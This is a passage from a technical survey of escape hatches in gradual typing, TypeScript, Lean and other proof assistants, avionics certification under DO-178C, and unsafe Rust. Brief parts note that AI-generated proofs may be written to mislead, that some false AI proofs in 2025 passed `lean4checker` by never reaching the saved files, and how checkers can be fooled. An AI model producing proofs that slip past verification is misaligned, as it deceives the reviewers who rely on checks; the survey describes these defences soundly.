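Other researchers tried faster, shallow checks that look only at a value's outer layer, such as whether it is a list but not what the list contains. Vitousek, Siek and Chaudhuri (2019) found that these checks made Python programs up to 6 times slower, and that programs slowed down as they gained types. They then reduced the overhead with an analysis that removes redundant checks. Shallow checks also catch fewer errors than full checks. According to *A Transient Semantics for Typed Racket* (2021), some programs that looked wrong ran without an error, and working out blame for shallow checks was slower than full checking in almost all cases.

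Adding types can still slow programs down. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Selection of Type Annotations for Performance Improvement in Gradual Typing*, used a tool to infer types for 41 Python programs. In one program, it found types for more than 80% of the places that could have one, and adding them all made the program slower than having none. This can happen because a type on a variable between two untyped pieces of code forces each value to cross the boundary between typed and untyped code twice. The researchers wrote a program that keeps only some of the inferred types, and 32 of the 41 Python programs ran faster with that selection than with all the inferred types. Romero, Isla and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling Gradual Types with Evidence*, built a compiler that matched and sometimes beat the leading research compiler, but they describe efficient checking in a production-quality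 compiler as "still an open issue".

A guarded hatch slows a program each time a value passes through it, so a single untyped function in a busy loop can slow the program more than a hundred that run once at start-up. `unsafe` blocks in Rust and `any` in TypeScript cause no such slowdown, because nothing checks the values that pass through them.

This overhead is a large part of why popular languages left out the run-time checks. *Dynamic Program Slices Change How Developers Diagnose Gradual Run-Time Type Errors* (2025) attributes TypeScript's decision to it, and Bauman and colleagues say few gradual type systems are sound because of worries about overhead and complexity. TypeScript's design goals also include types that the compiler can erase completely, and "a balance between correctness and productivity" instead of a provably correct type system.

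Safe TypeScript is a research version of TypeScript with run-time checks. Takikawa and colleagues cite its developers' finding that fully typed programs ran only 6.5% slower on average, but programs without type annotations ran 22 times slower. Most TypeScript projects that began as JavaScript had no types at the start, so the checks would have slowed them most before they gained any benefit.

### Casts, ignore comments and strict settings

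Programmers can also get past TypeScript's checker with a *type assertion*, such as `x as number`, which tells the compiler to treat a value as a number. Unlike a cast in Siek and Taha's language, it does nothing at run time. The compiler rejects `"23" as number` because text and numbers have too little in common, but accepts `("23" as any) as number`. A transitive consistency relation would have allowed the same two steps silently. In TypeScript the programmer has to write both, so at least a reviewer can search for them.

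TypeScript can be unsound even in code without escape hatches. Suppose a function expects a handler for all input events, but is given one written only for keyboard events. When the `strictFunctionTypes` setting is off, the compiler accepts this. If the function then passes the handler a mouse event, the handler looks for a key code that doesn't exist. Turning the setting on makes the compiler reject the handler.

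That setting belongs to the same strict mode as `noImplicitAny`. Strict mode is now on by default because, according to Microsoft, most new projects wanted it. A project can still turn it off with one line in its configuration file. Strict mode would not catch the mistake in the age program, because `fromForm` uses an explicit `any`. Banning explicit uses as well requires a separate linter.

To restore the run-time check, programmers can declare uncertain data as `unknown` instead of `any`. The compiler then rejects most uses of the value until the code has tested its type, though a type assertion can bypass this requirement.

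The comments `@ts-ignore` and `@ts-expect-error` hide every error the checker finds on the next line, including any from mistakes someone adds there later. If the line has no errors, the compiler reports an unused `@ts-expect-error` but not an unused `@ts-ignore`, which can stay in the code unnoticed after the original problem is fixed. SitePoint's *TypeScript 6.0 Migration* treats both comments as temporary and advises teams to remove them as they make permanent fixes.

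## How do proof assistants track what was assumed instead of proved?

Lean's command for listing axioms shows which ones a theorem depends on, including those that come in through files the theorem's author has never opened. TypeScript has no comparable command for listing the values in a file that originally came from an `any` somewhere else.

People who use a proof assistant write mathematical statements in a formal language and prove them, usually with *tactics*, small programs that search for a proof or fill in routine steps. Tactics can be complicated and have bugs, so Lean translates each finished proof into a minimal language and passes it to the *kernel*, a small program that checks every step against the rules of the logic. *What is the kernel?* explains that this lets Lean offer features such as programmable syntax without requiring readers to trust the code behind them. If a buggy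 tactic produces a wrong proof, the kernel should reject it, so the trusted base includes the kernel but not the tactics.

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type. The kernel checks a proof much as a compiler checks that an argument has the type a function expects. An axiom is a value that someone has declared to have a certain type without constructing it.

### Axioms, sorry and native_decide

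Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, which Lean's manual describes as known to be consistent:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal, so either can replace the other.
- `Quot.sound`: if someone defines a new type by treating related values as the same, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, then related values become equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one member, there is a function that picks one. In the words of Lean's textbook, this "magically produces 'data' from a proposition".

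Users can declare more axioms, and Lean cannot check that they are true or even consistent. A harmful axiom can look reasonable. The manual's example concerns functions that take a list of items of any type and return a list of the same type, such as a function that reverses a list. The axiom says that changing each item before applying such a function gives the same result as changing each item afterward. This looks reasonable because the function seems unable to examine the items, and for certain programming languages it is a theorem. In Lean, however, the standard axioms allow a function that returns an empty list if the items are whole numbers and returns any other list unchanged. For a list whose only item is not a number, changing that item to 42 before applying the function gives an empty list, while changing it afterward gives a list containing 42. Anyone who adds the axiom can therefore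 prove a contradiction, and from that any statement.

In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a proof that the author has not written yet. Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, and prints a warning. The author can then use the unfinished result elsewhere, which helps in planning a long proof from the top down.

The tactic `native_decide` is for statements that a calculation can settle. The ordinary version, `decide`, has the kernel carry out the calculation step by step, which is slow. `native_decide` compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom asserting the result. In the discussion *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025), Lean developer Henrik Böving explained that this can be several orders of magnitude faster. One use is checking certificates of hundreds of megabytes or more from other software,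 which are too large for the kernel to handle.

Relying on a proof that uses `native_decide` means trusting Lean's whole compiler and every faster version of a function that a library substitutes for the original, because nothing checks that the two versions agree. A user who supplies a wrong replacement can prove false statements. GasStationManager's solution is to have an AI agent look for a second proof without `native_decide`, and to count the use as verified only when such a proof has been found.

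*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), an analysis of a trading card game, shows a typical use of `native_decide`. A Python program proposes a mixture of strategies, and Lean uses the tactic with exact fractions to check that no single strategy does better against it. A false theorem could result from an error in Lean's compiler, but not from one in the Python program.

Lean used to have a single axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, for all calculations that proofs left to the compiler, so a reader could see that a proof relied on the compiler but not for which calculations. Since version 4.29, each such calculation has had its own axiom. For a proof that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500, the axiom states only that sum.

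### A theorem that relies on an unfinished lemma

In the program below, theorem A uses lemma B, which its author has left as `sorry`.

```lean
theorem lemmaB (n : Nat) : n < n * n := by
  sorry

theorem theoremA : 1 < 1 * 1 := lemmaB 1

#print axioms theoremA
-- 'theoremA' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lemma B states that every whole number is smaller than its square. That holds from 2 up but is false for 0 and 1. Theorem A, that 1 is less than 1, follows from applying the lemma to 1.

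Nothing looks wrong in A's own text, which contains no `sorry` and uses B correctly. Lean attaches the `sorry` warning to B and shows a blue double tick beside A. If B were in a library from another project, a reader of A could easily miss the warning.

The last line of the program prints the axioms that A depends on. The command starts from A's proof, which mentions B, and continues to B's proof, which mentions `sorryAx`. It follows every link until it reaches axioms, so it would print the same axioms if fifty lemmas stood between A and the `sorry`. Anyone who then tried to finish B would find that it requires `n` to be greater than 1. With that condition added, B can be proved, but the proof of A fails.

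This is a much stronger check than Rust's `forbid(unsafe_code)`, which does not check libraries. However, the list contains only the names of the axioms, not how the theorem came to depend on them. A separate tool, gonzalgo, identifies which step introduced an axiom and surveys whole libraries instead of single theorems.

### Lean's four levels of checking

Lean's guidance on validating proofs describes four checks of increasing strength. The right one depends on whether the proof is *honest*, though possibly mistaken, or *malicious*, meaning its code may be written to mislead the reader or exploit bugs. The guidance treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Each check in the table also gives the protection of the ones above it.

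| Check | What it adds protection against | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double tick in the editor | A `sorry` or gap in this theorem's own proof; honest bugs in tactics | That the libraries' authors are honest, stated their theorems correctly and used no unsound axioms |
| List of axioms | A `sorry`, gap or added axiom anywhere in the dependencies | That the libraries' authors are honest and stated their theorems correctly |
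| Replay with `lean4checker` | Bugs in how Lean keeps track of theorems; code that adds a theorem without sending it to the kernel | That the authors have not attacked the reader's computer or changed how Lean interprets the statement |
| `comparator` with several kernels | Deliberately malicious proofs; a bug in some of the kernels but not all | The file that states the theorem and everything it imports, the sandbox, `comparator` itself and Lean's logic |

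The list of axioms is not enough to guard against a dishonest author, because Lean lets users program Lean itself. In 2023, Jannis Limperg used this ability to "prove" a false statement without the list revealing the trick. Niels Voss recounts the episode in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) opened, and believes it led to `lean4checker`. This tool has Lean's kernel recheck the theorems and proofs that Lean has saved to disk, without rerunning any tactics. The kernel rejects any theorem that lacks a valid proof. Lean now includes the tool as `leanchecker`.

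Replaying has two gaps. `lean4checker` doesn't check that the theorem the reader is interested in is present, so it reports no error if that theorem never reached the saved files, as happened with some false proofs from an AI system in 2025. Someone also has to build the project first, which runs the author's code, and that code could take over the computer before the check begins.

`comparator` deals with both problems. A trusted person writes a *challenge* file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of its proof. Someone else submits a *solution* file with the proof. Böving, who developed the tool, explained how it works in answer to questions from Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*:

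1. `comparator` reads the names of the theorems and a list of permitted axioms from Comparator's settings file, and compiles the challenge.
2. It compiles the solution in a sandbox, which restricts what the solution's code can do to the computer.
3. A separate process, also in a sandbox, exports the compiled solution in a simpler format.
4. `comparator` rejects the solution if it contains an axiom that is not on the list.
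5. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement uses, is identical in both files.
6. It runs the kernel on the exported proof.

The early version's checking logic was only 176 lines of code. Most of the running time went on the precautions in the first three steps. Böving reported that one proof took 20 seconds on a single processor core, which is acceptable for a final verdict. Others in the discussion wanted a faster version for training AI systems, which involves checking many proofs, but Böving did not want the meaning of the official tool's verdict to depend on its settings.

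Readers can also check a proof with several separately written kernels, so that one bug is less likely to affect them all. Lean now ships with five. Lean's Kernel Arena tests these and other checkers on valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026 it covered 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, and 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof. The five that ship with Lean accepted none, although they could share a flaw that the tests do not cover.

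*A trace costs one quantifier* (2026), a paper on the complexity of nonlocal games, uses all of these stronger checks. Its main theorem depends only on the three standard axioms, and its proof passes both `leanchecker` and an independent kernel called nanoda. A challenge file states the theorem using only its own definitions and those in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, so a reader can run `comparator` with a single command.

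### Why a person still has to read the statement

A proof can pass all of these checks and still establish something other than what its author claims. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, regardless of what it says. Authors can also redefine the whole numbers, so that a statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is about something else.

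An assumption can also move from an axiom into the theorem's own conditions, where the list of axioms doesn't show it. For example:

```lean
theorem surprising (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

This theorem states that a number equals its successor if it is below zero, and Lean's `Nat` type has no such numbers. Someone reading quickly might miss that condition and think the theorem covers every number. The proof is valid and uses no axioms, but the theorem is useless. The same problem would be hard to see in a longer statement with conditions spread over several definitions.

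Putting an assumption in a theorem's conditions is often the right choice, as long as readers can find it. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, proves a result about players who commit to cooperating. The result holds only if an outside service truthfully reports what the players intend. The paper puts this assumption in a definition called `TrustedOracle`. It then gives one example that meets the definition and one that doesn't, which shows that the condition can be satisfied but isn't automatically true.

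The text a reader has to check can be much shorter than the proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) lists ten definitions that all its results depend on, including what counts as a program and how to measure the length of a proof. One file restates all ten for readers, and the compiler checks that each restatement matches the original.

A challenge file reduces the reading in the same way, but its author can make mistakes too. Rute expected many challenges to contain errors and many proofs to arrive without a challenge, and therefore suggested producing the challenge from the solution, perhaps automatically. Böving called this "an easy trap", because the method depends on a challenge that the solution's author has not influenced. Timothy Chow, in the discussion on unsolved problems, thought famous conjectures were easier, since experts can agree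 on the formal statement in advance. For an ordinary lemma in a new paper, the average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the formal and written versions match.

### Other proof assistants and program verifiers

Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a command much like Lean's, `Print Assumptions`. According to Coq's *Vernacular commands*, it displays the axioms, parameters and variables that a theorem depends on. The command also searches proofs that are normally hidden from the rest of the system and follows their dependencies in turn. A proof that ends with `Admitted` becomes an axiom, so it appears in the list. The list can also show that a theorem depends on hardware. Rocq treats its fast floating-point operations as axioms because they use the computer's processor and rely on it following the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

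Isabelle uses *oracles*, which are procedures that can create a theorem without a proof. Its version of `sorry` calls an oracle named `skip_proof` (Makarius, *Pure/skip_proof.ML*). The command `thm_oracles` lists the oracles a theorem depends on. Isabelle rejects `sorry` outside interactive work unless the user turns on the `quick_and_dirty` setting.

Another proof assistant, HOL4, attaches the record to the theorem itself. As HOL's *mk_oracle_thm* explains, a theorem from an oracle carries a tag, and every theorem derived from it inherits the tag. An untagged theorem comes entirely from proof steps in HOL's logic.

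Dafny, Verus and SPARK verify ordinary programs. The programmer writes what each procedure requires and guarantees, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code complies. All three tools have an assume statement, which adds a claim that the solver uses without proof. If a programmer assumes something false, the solver will accept any claim about the code that follows, as with a false axiom in Lean.

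These tools verify one procedure at a time. When procedure A calls procedure B, the solver relies on B's stated guarantee without examining B's code, so the result for A does not show any assumptions made inside B. Dafny's `audit` command can list a program's assumptions by location, which helps a reviewer find them but does not show which results depend on each one. Searching a Verus project for `assume` is less reliable because it misses other escape hatches, such as `external_body`, which makes the tool accept a function's guarantee without checking its code.

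| Tool | Unproved assumptions | How to find them | Traced through dependencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | `axiom`, `sorry`, `native_decide` | `#print axioms` | Yes |
| Rocq | `Axiom`, `Admitted` | `Print Assumptions` | Yes |
| Isabelle | `sorry` and other oracles | `thm_oracles` | Yes |
| HOL4 | Theorems from oracles | Tag on the theorem | Yes |
| Dafny | `assume`, lemmas without a proof | `audit` | No, listed by location |
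| Verus and SPARK | Assume statements and other markers | Search of the source code | No |

### What projects allow

Mathlib accepts neither unfinished proofs nor new axioms, but in 2025 it enforced this partly through human review. Rute (2025) asked about its safeguards that May in *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, and Yury Kudryashov replied that reviewers would decline any contribution with an `axiom` command. They relied on Lean's warning to catch `sorry`. No automatic test checked the list of axioms. Kudryashov acknowledged that this was not a complete guarantee, but thought it worked well as long as nobody tried to fool the reviewers. Mathlib also bans `native_decide`.

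Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs makes a similar distinction for proofs from outside solvers. Peter Lammich explained that contributors may use the `smt` tactic, because Isabelle's kernel replays the solver's proof, but not `smt_oracle`, which accepts the solver's answer without checking it. Until October 2017 the archive also banned `smt`, because an outside tool might stop working.

Other projects test for axioms automatically. In Lean, an author can write the expected list of axioms above a `#print axioms` command and add `#guard_msgs`, which causes an error if the actual list differs. This catches a new axiom introduced by a library change, even if nobody has edited the project's own files. The ICML workshop paper applies such a test to all 56 of its declarations, so the build fails if any of them starts to depend on `sorry` or a custom axiom. A contributor could edit the expected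 list to make the test pass, but reviewers would see that edit in the submitted change.

Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs uses the strongest check and verifies every submitted solution with `comparator`.

Some work needs an extra axiom, for instance when a proof uses an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean. Rute would not rule this out, but thought that every added axiom "makes the proof twice as hard to trust". Other projects have to exclude even a standard axiom. Brasca (2025), in *Checking which axioms are used in a project*, asked how to ensure that no theorem in a whole project used `Classical.choice`, which nearly all other Lean users accept. The project had to exclude it because it was about a form of geometry that is incompatible with ordinary classical logic.

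## How does certified avionics software enter service with known shortfalls?

Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem because its kernel has checked everything else. Aviation authorities have no such kernel and approve aircraft software mainly on evidence of how a company developed, reviewed and tested it. A known shortfall is therefore usually an unfixed fault, an incomplete test or a skipped step.

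### What DO-178C requires

Companies that write avionics software generally follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA released in 2011. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the standard as a set of objectives, activities that can meet them and descriptions of the evidence a company needs. EASA accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with its regulations. A company can use another method if it is equally safe and EASA approves it.

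Engineers first work out how badly a failure of each function could affect the aircraft. The severity of the worst failure sets the software's level, and the level determines which objectives apply.

| Level | Worst failure the software could contribute to | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft |
| B | Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people |
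| C | Major | A significant loss of safety margin or a significant extra load on the crew |
| D | Minor | A slight loss of safety margin |
| E | No safety effect | No objectives apply |

EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), a proposed memorandum on the previous edition of the standard, gives the example of a navigation function. Losing navigation may be only a Minor failure, but misleading navigation is usually Major, because the crew may act on it. If a company can show that a fault in the operating system could shut navigation down but not make it misleading, the operating system needs to meet only Level D.

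Level D requires much less than the higher levels. The company must show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, but Level D has no objectives for verifying the source code. At Levels A and B, many checks also require independence, which means that someone other than the author of the work must do them. Level A requires independence for the most objectives.

Most of this evidence comes from plans, reviews and tests. Formal proof is optional, and a company that uses it under the DO-333 supplement must also apply DO-178C. Software can therefore meet every Level A objective without any machine-checked proof. "Unproven" here means that the company has not fully met an objective, which is a weaker meaning than in Lean.

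The standard limits how much companies can rely on unchecked tools. Under the 2011 memorandum, a company must qualify a tool, which means gathering evidence that it is dependable, if the tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output. If engineers review everything a test generator produces, the generator needs no qualification. CertiBlock's rewriting code is likewise outside the trusted base because its output is checked.

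### Six routes loosely called waivers

Civil aviation has several ways to accept a shortfall, depending on the kind of rule involved. People sometimes call any accepted shortfall a waiver, the term NASA used on the Space Shuttle. An aircraft must comply with regulations. DO-178C is one accepted way to show that its software complies, and a company's plans describe how it will meet DO-178C. A company can therefore depart from its plans, or leave a problem open, without breaking a regulation.

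| Route | What falls short | Who accepts it | Where the record is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problem report | A recorded problem is not closed at approval | The applicant assesses it; the authority can review it | The summary of open reports |
| Deviation from an approved plan | The company used a different method from the one it planned | The authority, in its dealings with the applicant | The accomplishment summary, a final account of how the company complied |
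| Justified gap in structural coverage | Tests did not exercise some of the code | The applicant justifies it; the authority can review it | The verification results |
| Deactivated code | Some code should not run in this version of the product | The applicant justifies it; the authority can review it | The plans and design documents |
| Finding of equivalent safety | The design does not literally meet a regulation, but other features compensate | The authority | A formal finding linked to the aircraft's certificate |
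| Exemption | The design does not have to meet a regulation | The authority, after a formal request | A published decision, with any conditions |

*Structural coverage* measures which parts of the code the tests run. Suppose a function has a branch that handles a sensor value the hardware can't produce, so no test of the complete system reaches it. The company may need to add a test, correct a requirement or remove the code. It can also keep the branch and explain why the missing coverage is acceptable.

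Deactivated code has a purpose, but not in the version in question. It may support optional equipment that one airline did not buy. The company has to show that this code can't run by accident. Code that serves no requirement is *dead code*, which the company would normally remove.

Exemptions and findings of equivalent safety concern the regulations, while an ordinary software fault would normally go into a problem report. In the United States, a company that wants an exemption has to explain why granting it would serve the public interest and not reduce safety.

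Regulators and industry disagreed about the boundary between deviations and problem reports. In 2018, EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed joint guidance on open problem reports. The draft, in EASA's *Regular update of AMC-20* (2018), counted some deviations as process problems. In a set of industry comments on the draft, also titled *Regular update of AMC-20* (2018), the General Aviation Manufacturers Association objected that a deviation is either acceptable or not. If the new method still meets the objective, the company only has to note the change in its accomplishment summary or next plan. If the objective remains partly unmet, for instance because verification is incomplete, the company has to do the missing work or report an open problem that may affect safety.

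The regulators agreed and removed the word "deviation" from the definition. In EASA's *Regular update of AMC-20* (2020), which collects their replies to comments, they added that a company might still open a report to track an accepted change of process. Because this is optional, someone who reads only the list of open reports could miss accepted deviations.

### When a problem report counts as open

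EASA published the final guidance, *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)*, in 2020, and the FAA followed with a nearly identical circular in 2022. The guidance covers systems, software and electronic hardware that could contribute to a Major or worse failure. As with DO-178C, companies can propose another method.

A problem report may describe a fault in the product, a failure to follow the development process or a defect in the documents and other data the company produced. It can be in any of four states:

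1. *Recorded*: someone has documented the problem.
2. *Classified*: the company has assigned it to a class.
3. *Resolved*: the company has corrected or fully mitigated the problem and verified the result, but has not formally reviewed and confirmed it.
4. *Closed*: a formal review has confirmed that the resolution is effective.

A report is open if it is not marked Closed when the authority approves the product, so an open report may describe a fault that the company has already fixed and tested. One commenter wanted the term to include problems found after approval. EASA declined because authorities request and assess open reports at the time of approval, although later problems still go through the company's reporting process.

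### Classifying a problem by its possible effect

Each open report gets one of four main classes. If more than one applies, the company must use the highest one in this table. The last two examples come from EASA's reply to a question about missing links between requirements and their code or tests.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A problem that may lead to a Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic failure, or affect compliance with operating rules | A fault that could make navigation mislead the crew |
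| Functional | Any other problem that may affect a function | A fault that could shut navigation down, where this would be only a Minor failure |
| Process | A failure in the development process that cannot affect safety or function | Missing links caused by a weakness in the process |
| Life-cycle data | A defect in documents or other development data that does not come from a process failure | A single missing link |

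The word "cannot" in the third class matters most when a company has not finished its checks. EASA's example is a requirement that a company did not fully verify because of a process deficiency. Suppose a navigation display must remove the aircraft's position within a second of losing its signal. The company planned to test this under several processor loads but left the heaviest one out of the test procedure.

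Although the cause is a process failure, the company has to use a higher class than Process. Nobody knows whether the display is fast enough under the heaviest load, so the company can't claim that the problem has no effect. The report is Significant if an old position could mislead the crew badly enough to cause a Major failure, and Functional if the worst result would be Minor. Running the missing test could show whether the display is fast enough.

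An undetermined effect counts against the software, much as a sound checker rejects any program it cannot verify. The consequence is milder, though, because a higher class brings more scrutiny but does not in itself prevent approval.

Suppliers often don't know how serious a fault will be because they don't know which aircraft will use their equipment. Under the 2018 draft, they were to consider the "potential worst-case effect". The manufacturers' association called this approach a burden and wanted the companies responsible for each product to judge the effect on the aircraft. EASA dropped the phrase, and suppliers should now classify a report as Significant if it could be either Functional or Significant depending on the installation. For example, an engine maker may regard a loss of thrust as a Minor effect on the engine, but it could be worse for the aircraft. The engine maker should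 classify the report as Significant unless it can confirm that the effect on the aircraft is no more than Minor.

### How a mitigation can lower the class

A problem report's class depends on the effect that remains after any known mitigation. The avionics company Astronautics described a software fault that has a Major effect when an installer wires the equipment for one configuration. The supplier could classify the report as Functional, with a Minor effect, if the customer agreed not to use that configuration. The final guidance allows this if the supplier validates the mitigation with whoever controls it and the mitigation remains acceptable for the approval. The software is still faulty, so someone else must avoid the dangerous case, as the caller of an unsafe function must in Rust.

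Rolls-Royce warned that if mitigations could lower a problem report's class, a company might rely on some behaviour of the hardware, then change it without reassessing the report. Rolls-Royce suggested that a mitigation could justify leaving a problem open but should not change its class. EASA replied that most open reports would then be classed as Significant, which would make the essential ones harder to see. EASA made the companies involved responsible for recording mitigations and keeping them in place.

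If nearly every report is in the highest class, the class no longer helps a reviewer decide what to read first. But under EASA's rule, a report can look minor solely because of a condition that someone might later change.

Another commenter raised the case of software that compensates for a first failure so well that the crew never notices it. The aircraft still works, but it has less protection against a second failure. The commenter wanted a more prominent category for such losses of robustness. EASA answered that the report belongs under Life-cycle data, the lowest of the four classes, if a company confirms that the problem has no potential effect on safety or function after mitigation, and no process failure caused it. A company can create a subclass to draw attention to these reports.

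### What may stay open

After classifying a report, the company has to determine whether the problem limits how anyone can use the product, and whether it is related to other open reports. For Significant and Functional reports, it also has to find the underlying technical cause.

The manufacturers' association objected to the requirement to find a problem's cause. It argued that this can take much longer than fixing the problem, and that engineers may understand a fault well enough to contain it without knowing exactly why it happens. EASA kept the requirement but accepted that there could be exceptions case by case. The association also wanted to limit the Significant class to problems that cause a serious failure, excluding those that only contribute to one. Two faults with Minor effects can combine into a Major failure, and the association considered assessing such combinations a burden.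 EASA kept the wider definition.

A company can leave a Significant report unresolved at approval if it has a mitigation or justification, so a product can enter service with open reports in the highest class. The company makes the case for leaving a report open, and under the guidance the decision "may involve coordination with the certification authority". No rule requires the authority to sign each report separately, as it would sign an exemption.

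The company then prepares a summary for the other companies affected, and gives it to the authority on request. For the wiring fault, with some invented details, an entry might contain the following:

| Required information | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and affected item | Report 214, display software |
| Title and description that the affected companies can understand | The display may keep showing an old heading |
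| Conditions in which the problem occurs | Only with wiring for two heading sources, after one of them fails |
| Class | Functional |
| Known relationships with other reports | None |
| Mitigation or justification | The aircraft manufacturer has agreed not to use this wiring; the remaining effect is Minor |
| Limitations and restrictions | Do not wire the unit for two heading sources |

For a Process report, the summary describes how far the process failure might leave DO-178C's objectives unmet. Any report below Functional also needs a justification that the error cannot affect safety or function. The one exception to full reporting is that a company seeking approval for equipment separately from any aircraft may leave out Process and Life-cycle data reports that an installer does not need. The authority can still ask to see them.

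Companies have no fixed date for closing the remaining reports, but they may have to address them when they reuse the software. Under EASA's DO-178C guidance, companies that want to reuse older software should plan how to resolve any open reports that could affect safety in the new installation. Before they modify or reuse the software, they also have to correct any process failures that left objectives unmet, and EASA may ask for evidence that they have closed the reports.

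### Why regulators wrote the guidance

Part of the reason was administrative, as European and US guidance differed and neither was consistent across software, hardware and whole systems. EASA also reported that years of using its existing guidance had revealed several problems and room for misinterpretation. For example, an older scheme sorted problems into numbered types, and companies had put those with a minor safety effect into three different types because they read the definitions differently.

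The consultancy Patmos, in *How AMC/AC 20-189 Stops "Un-Accomplishment Summaries"*, also complained that many applicants left too much unfinished and abused the option to list open problems in their accomplishment summaries. Their long, unsorted lists made it hard for regulators to determine whether the product complied. Patmos blames this practice for faults in aircraft and for airworthiness directives, which are orders to correct unsafe conditions, but gives no supporting cases or figures.

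T. Reeve, commenting on the draft, described clients who kept some problems off the list. They put these problems in categories that did not appear in their plans, and a reviewer would find them only by watching the company search for every report that was not closed. Some clients also used the label "product enhancements" for requirements they had never fully implemented or tested. This is one person's account, so it does not show how common the practice was, but the industry's joint comments included a similar complaint that some organisations avoided a review by putting code that broke their own standards into a miscellaneous class.

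The regulators removed the draft's "Other" class and told companies to describe their full classification scheme to the authority. In reply to Reeve, they said that no class should be hidden and that requirements without full testing need a problem report. But they confirmed that genuine product improvements are not problem reports and fall outside the scheme. A company can therefore still keep a problem out of the scheme by calling it an improvement, unless someone checks that decision.

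Regulators chose not to limit the number of open reports. One aim of the 2018 proposal was to get companies to deal with problems earlier in development, so that regulators would not have to negotiate numerical targets or reduction plans with each applicant. Rodrigo Magalhaes of ANAC, Brazil's aviation authority, asked for an explicit warning about large numbers of open reports, arguing that they are harder to analyse together and may show that a product is not mature. EASA and the FAA fully agreed with the concern but added only a general introduction on managing reports promptly. If this proves insufficient, they can still ask a company for a plan to reduce its backlog.

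The replies also contain some evidence that minor exceptions accumulate. One commenter wanted to delete a suggestion that companies could use a quicker process to close reports about problems in documents. EASA kept it because, in its experience, such problems are otherwise "unduly kept open forever" and add to the growing number of open reports.

### How many reports stay open

Neither EASA's guidance nor the FAA's gives the number of reports that remain open in approved products. The closest thing to a figure in the consultation was Astronautics' warning that one summary could contain "potentially hundreds" of reports with at most a minor effect on safety. The company was arguing for less detailed reporting, and its figure is not a count from a real product. EASA allowed companies to filter the summaries they pass upwards if the full lists remain available, but did not accept large numbers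 as a reason not to report.

The guidance does not require companies to publish their summaries, so outsiders have no routine way to count the reports. A total would also be hard to interpret, because it would include faults that had been fixed but not formally closed, and could leave out accepted deviations and anything the company had classed as an improvement. A better measure of the remaining risk would be the number of open reports that are either Significant or in a lower class only because of a mitigation that someone has to maintain.

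## Do approved exceptions stay few?

Anyone can count the escape hatches in published Rust code, unlike open problem reports. Programmers share much of this code through the public repository crates.io. In three counts between 2018 and 2024, 19% to 29% of the repository's libraries and programs contained the keyword `unsafe`. Other ways of counting give figures from 8% to 73%.

### What to count

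Suppose 99 libraries contain no unsafe code, but all of them use a hundredth library that contains one short unsafe block. Only 1% of the libraries contain an exception, and it takes up a much smaller share of the lines, yet all 100 libraries rely on it. The number and size of unsafe blocks determine how much a reviewer has to read, but a programmer needs a program's transitive exposure to know whether it relies on unchecked code.

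In September 2018, Evans and colleagues analysed 15,097 *crates*, the units in which Rust compiles libraries and programs, and found the `unsafe` keyword in 29.4% of them. Over 90% of crates had fewer than ten unsafe blocks. But the keyword appeared in 52.5% of the most downloaded crates, so exceptions were more common in the code that people relied on most.

The researchers then followed function calls from crate to crate. Sometimes a program chooses which function to call only while it is running. When the researchers treated every such call as unsafe, 55% of crates had a function that might reach unsafe code, and when they treated these calls as safe, 46% did.

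A broader measure counts a crate as exposed if it or any of its dependencies contains unsafe code, whether or not it calls that code. By this measure, 73% of crates were exposed. More than half of those, 38% of the total, had no unsafe code of their own. (The same breakdown implies that 35% of crates used the keyword directly, not 29%, so these figures are approximate.)

The researchers treated Rust's standard library as safe in all of these figures, even though it contains unsafe code. If they had counted that code, nearly every crate would have been exposed to it.

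*How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?*, by Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues, tests a common claim that Rust programmers use unsafe code sparingly, keep it simple and hide it behind safe interfaces. The researchers examined 31,867 crates as they stood in January 2020 and found the `unsafe` keyword in 23.6% of them. Unsafe code made up at most a tenth of the statements in 92.3% of all crates, but that figure includes the many crates with none. Among the crates that had unsafe statements, about a quarter had at least 20% of their statements in unsafe code. The researchers therefore rejected the claim that programmers use unsafe code sparingly.

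They found better support for the claim that unsafe code is simple. They measured each block by its number of instructions in the compiler's intermediate form. The median was 10, fewer than the 12 needed for a block that calls an empty function twice. Three quarters of the blocks had 21 or fewer. But 78 blocks had between 2,000 and 21,306, and macros or scripts had generated most of these.

A few crates also account for many of the unsafe functions. About 557,000 (7.5%) of the 7.4 million functions in the study were unsafe. Nearly 45% of those only declared functions written in other languages, and these came from about 5% of the crates. The total number of uses therefore depends heavily on how much code a few generators produce.

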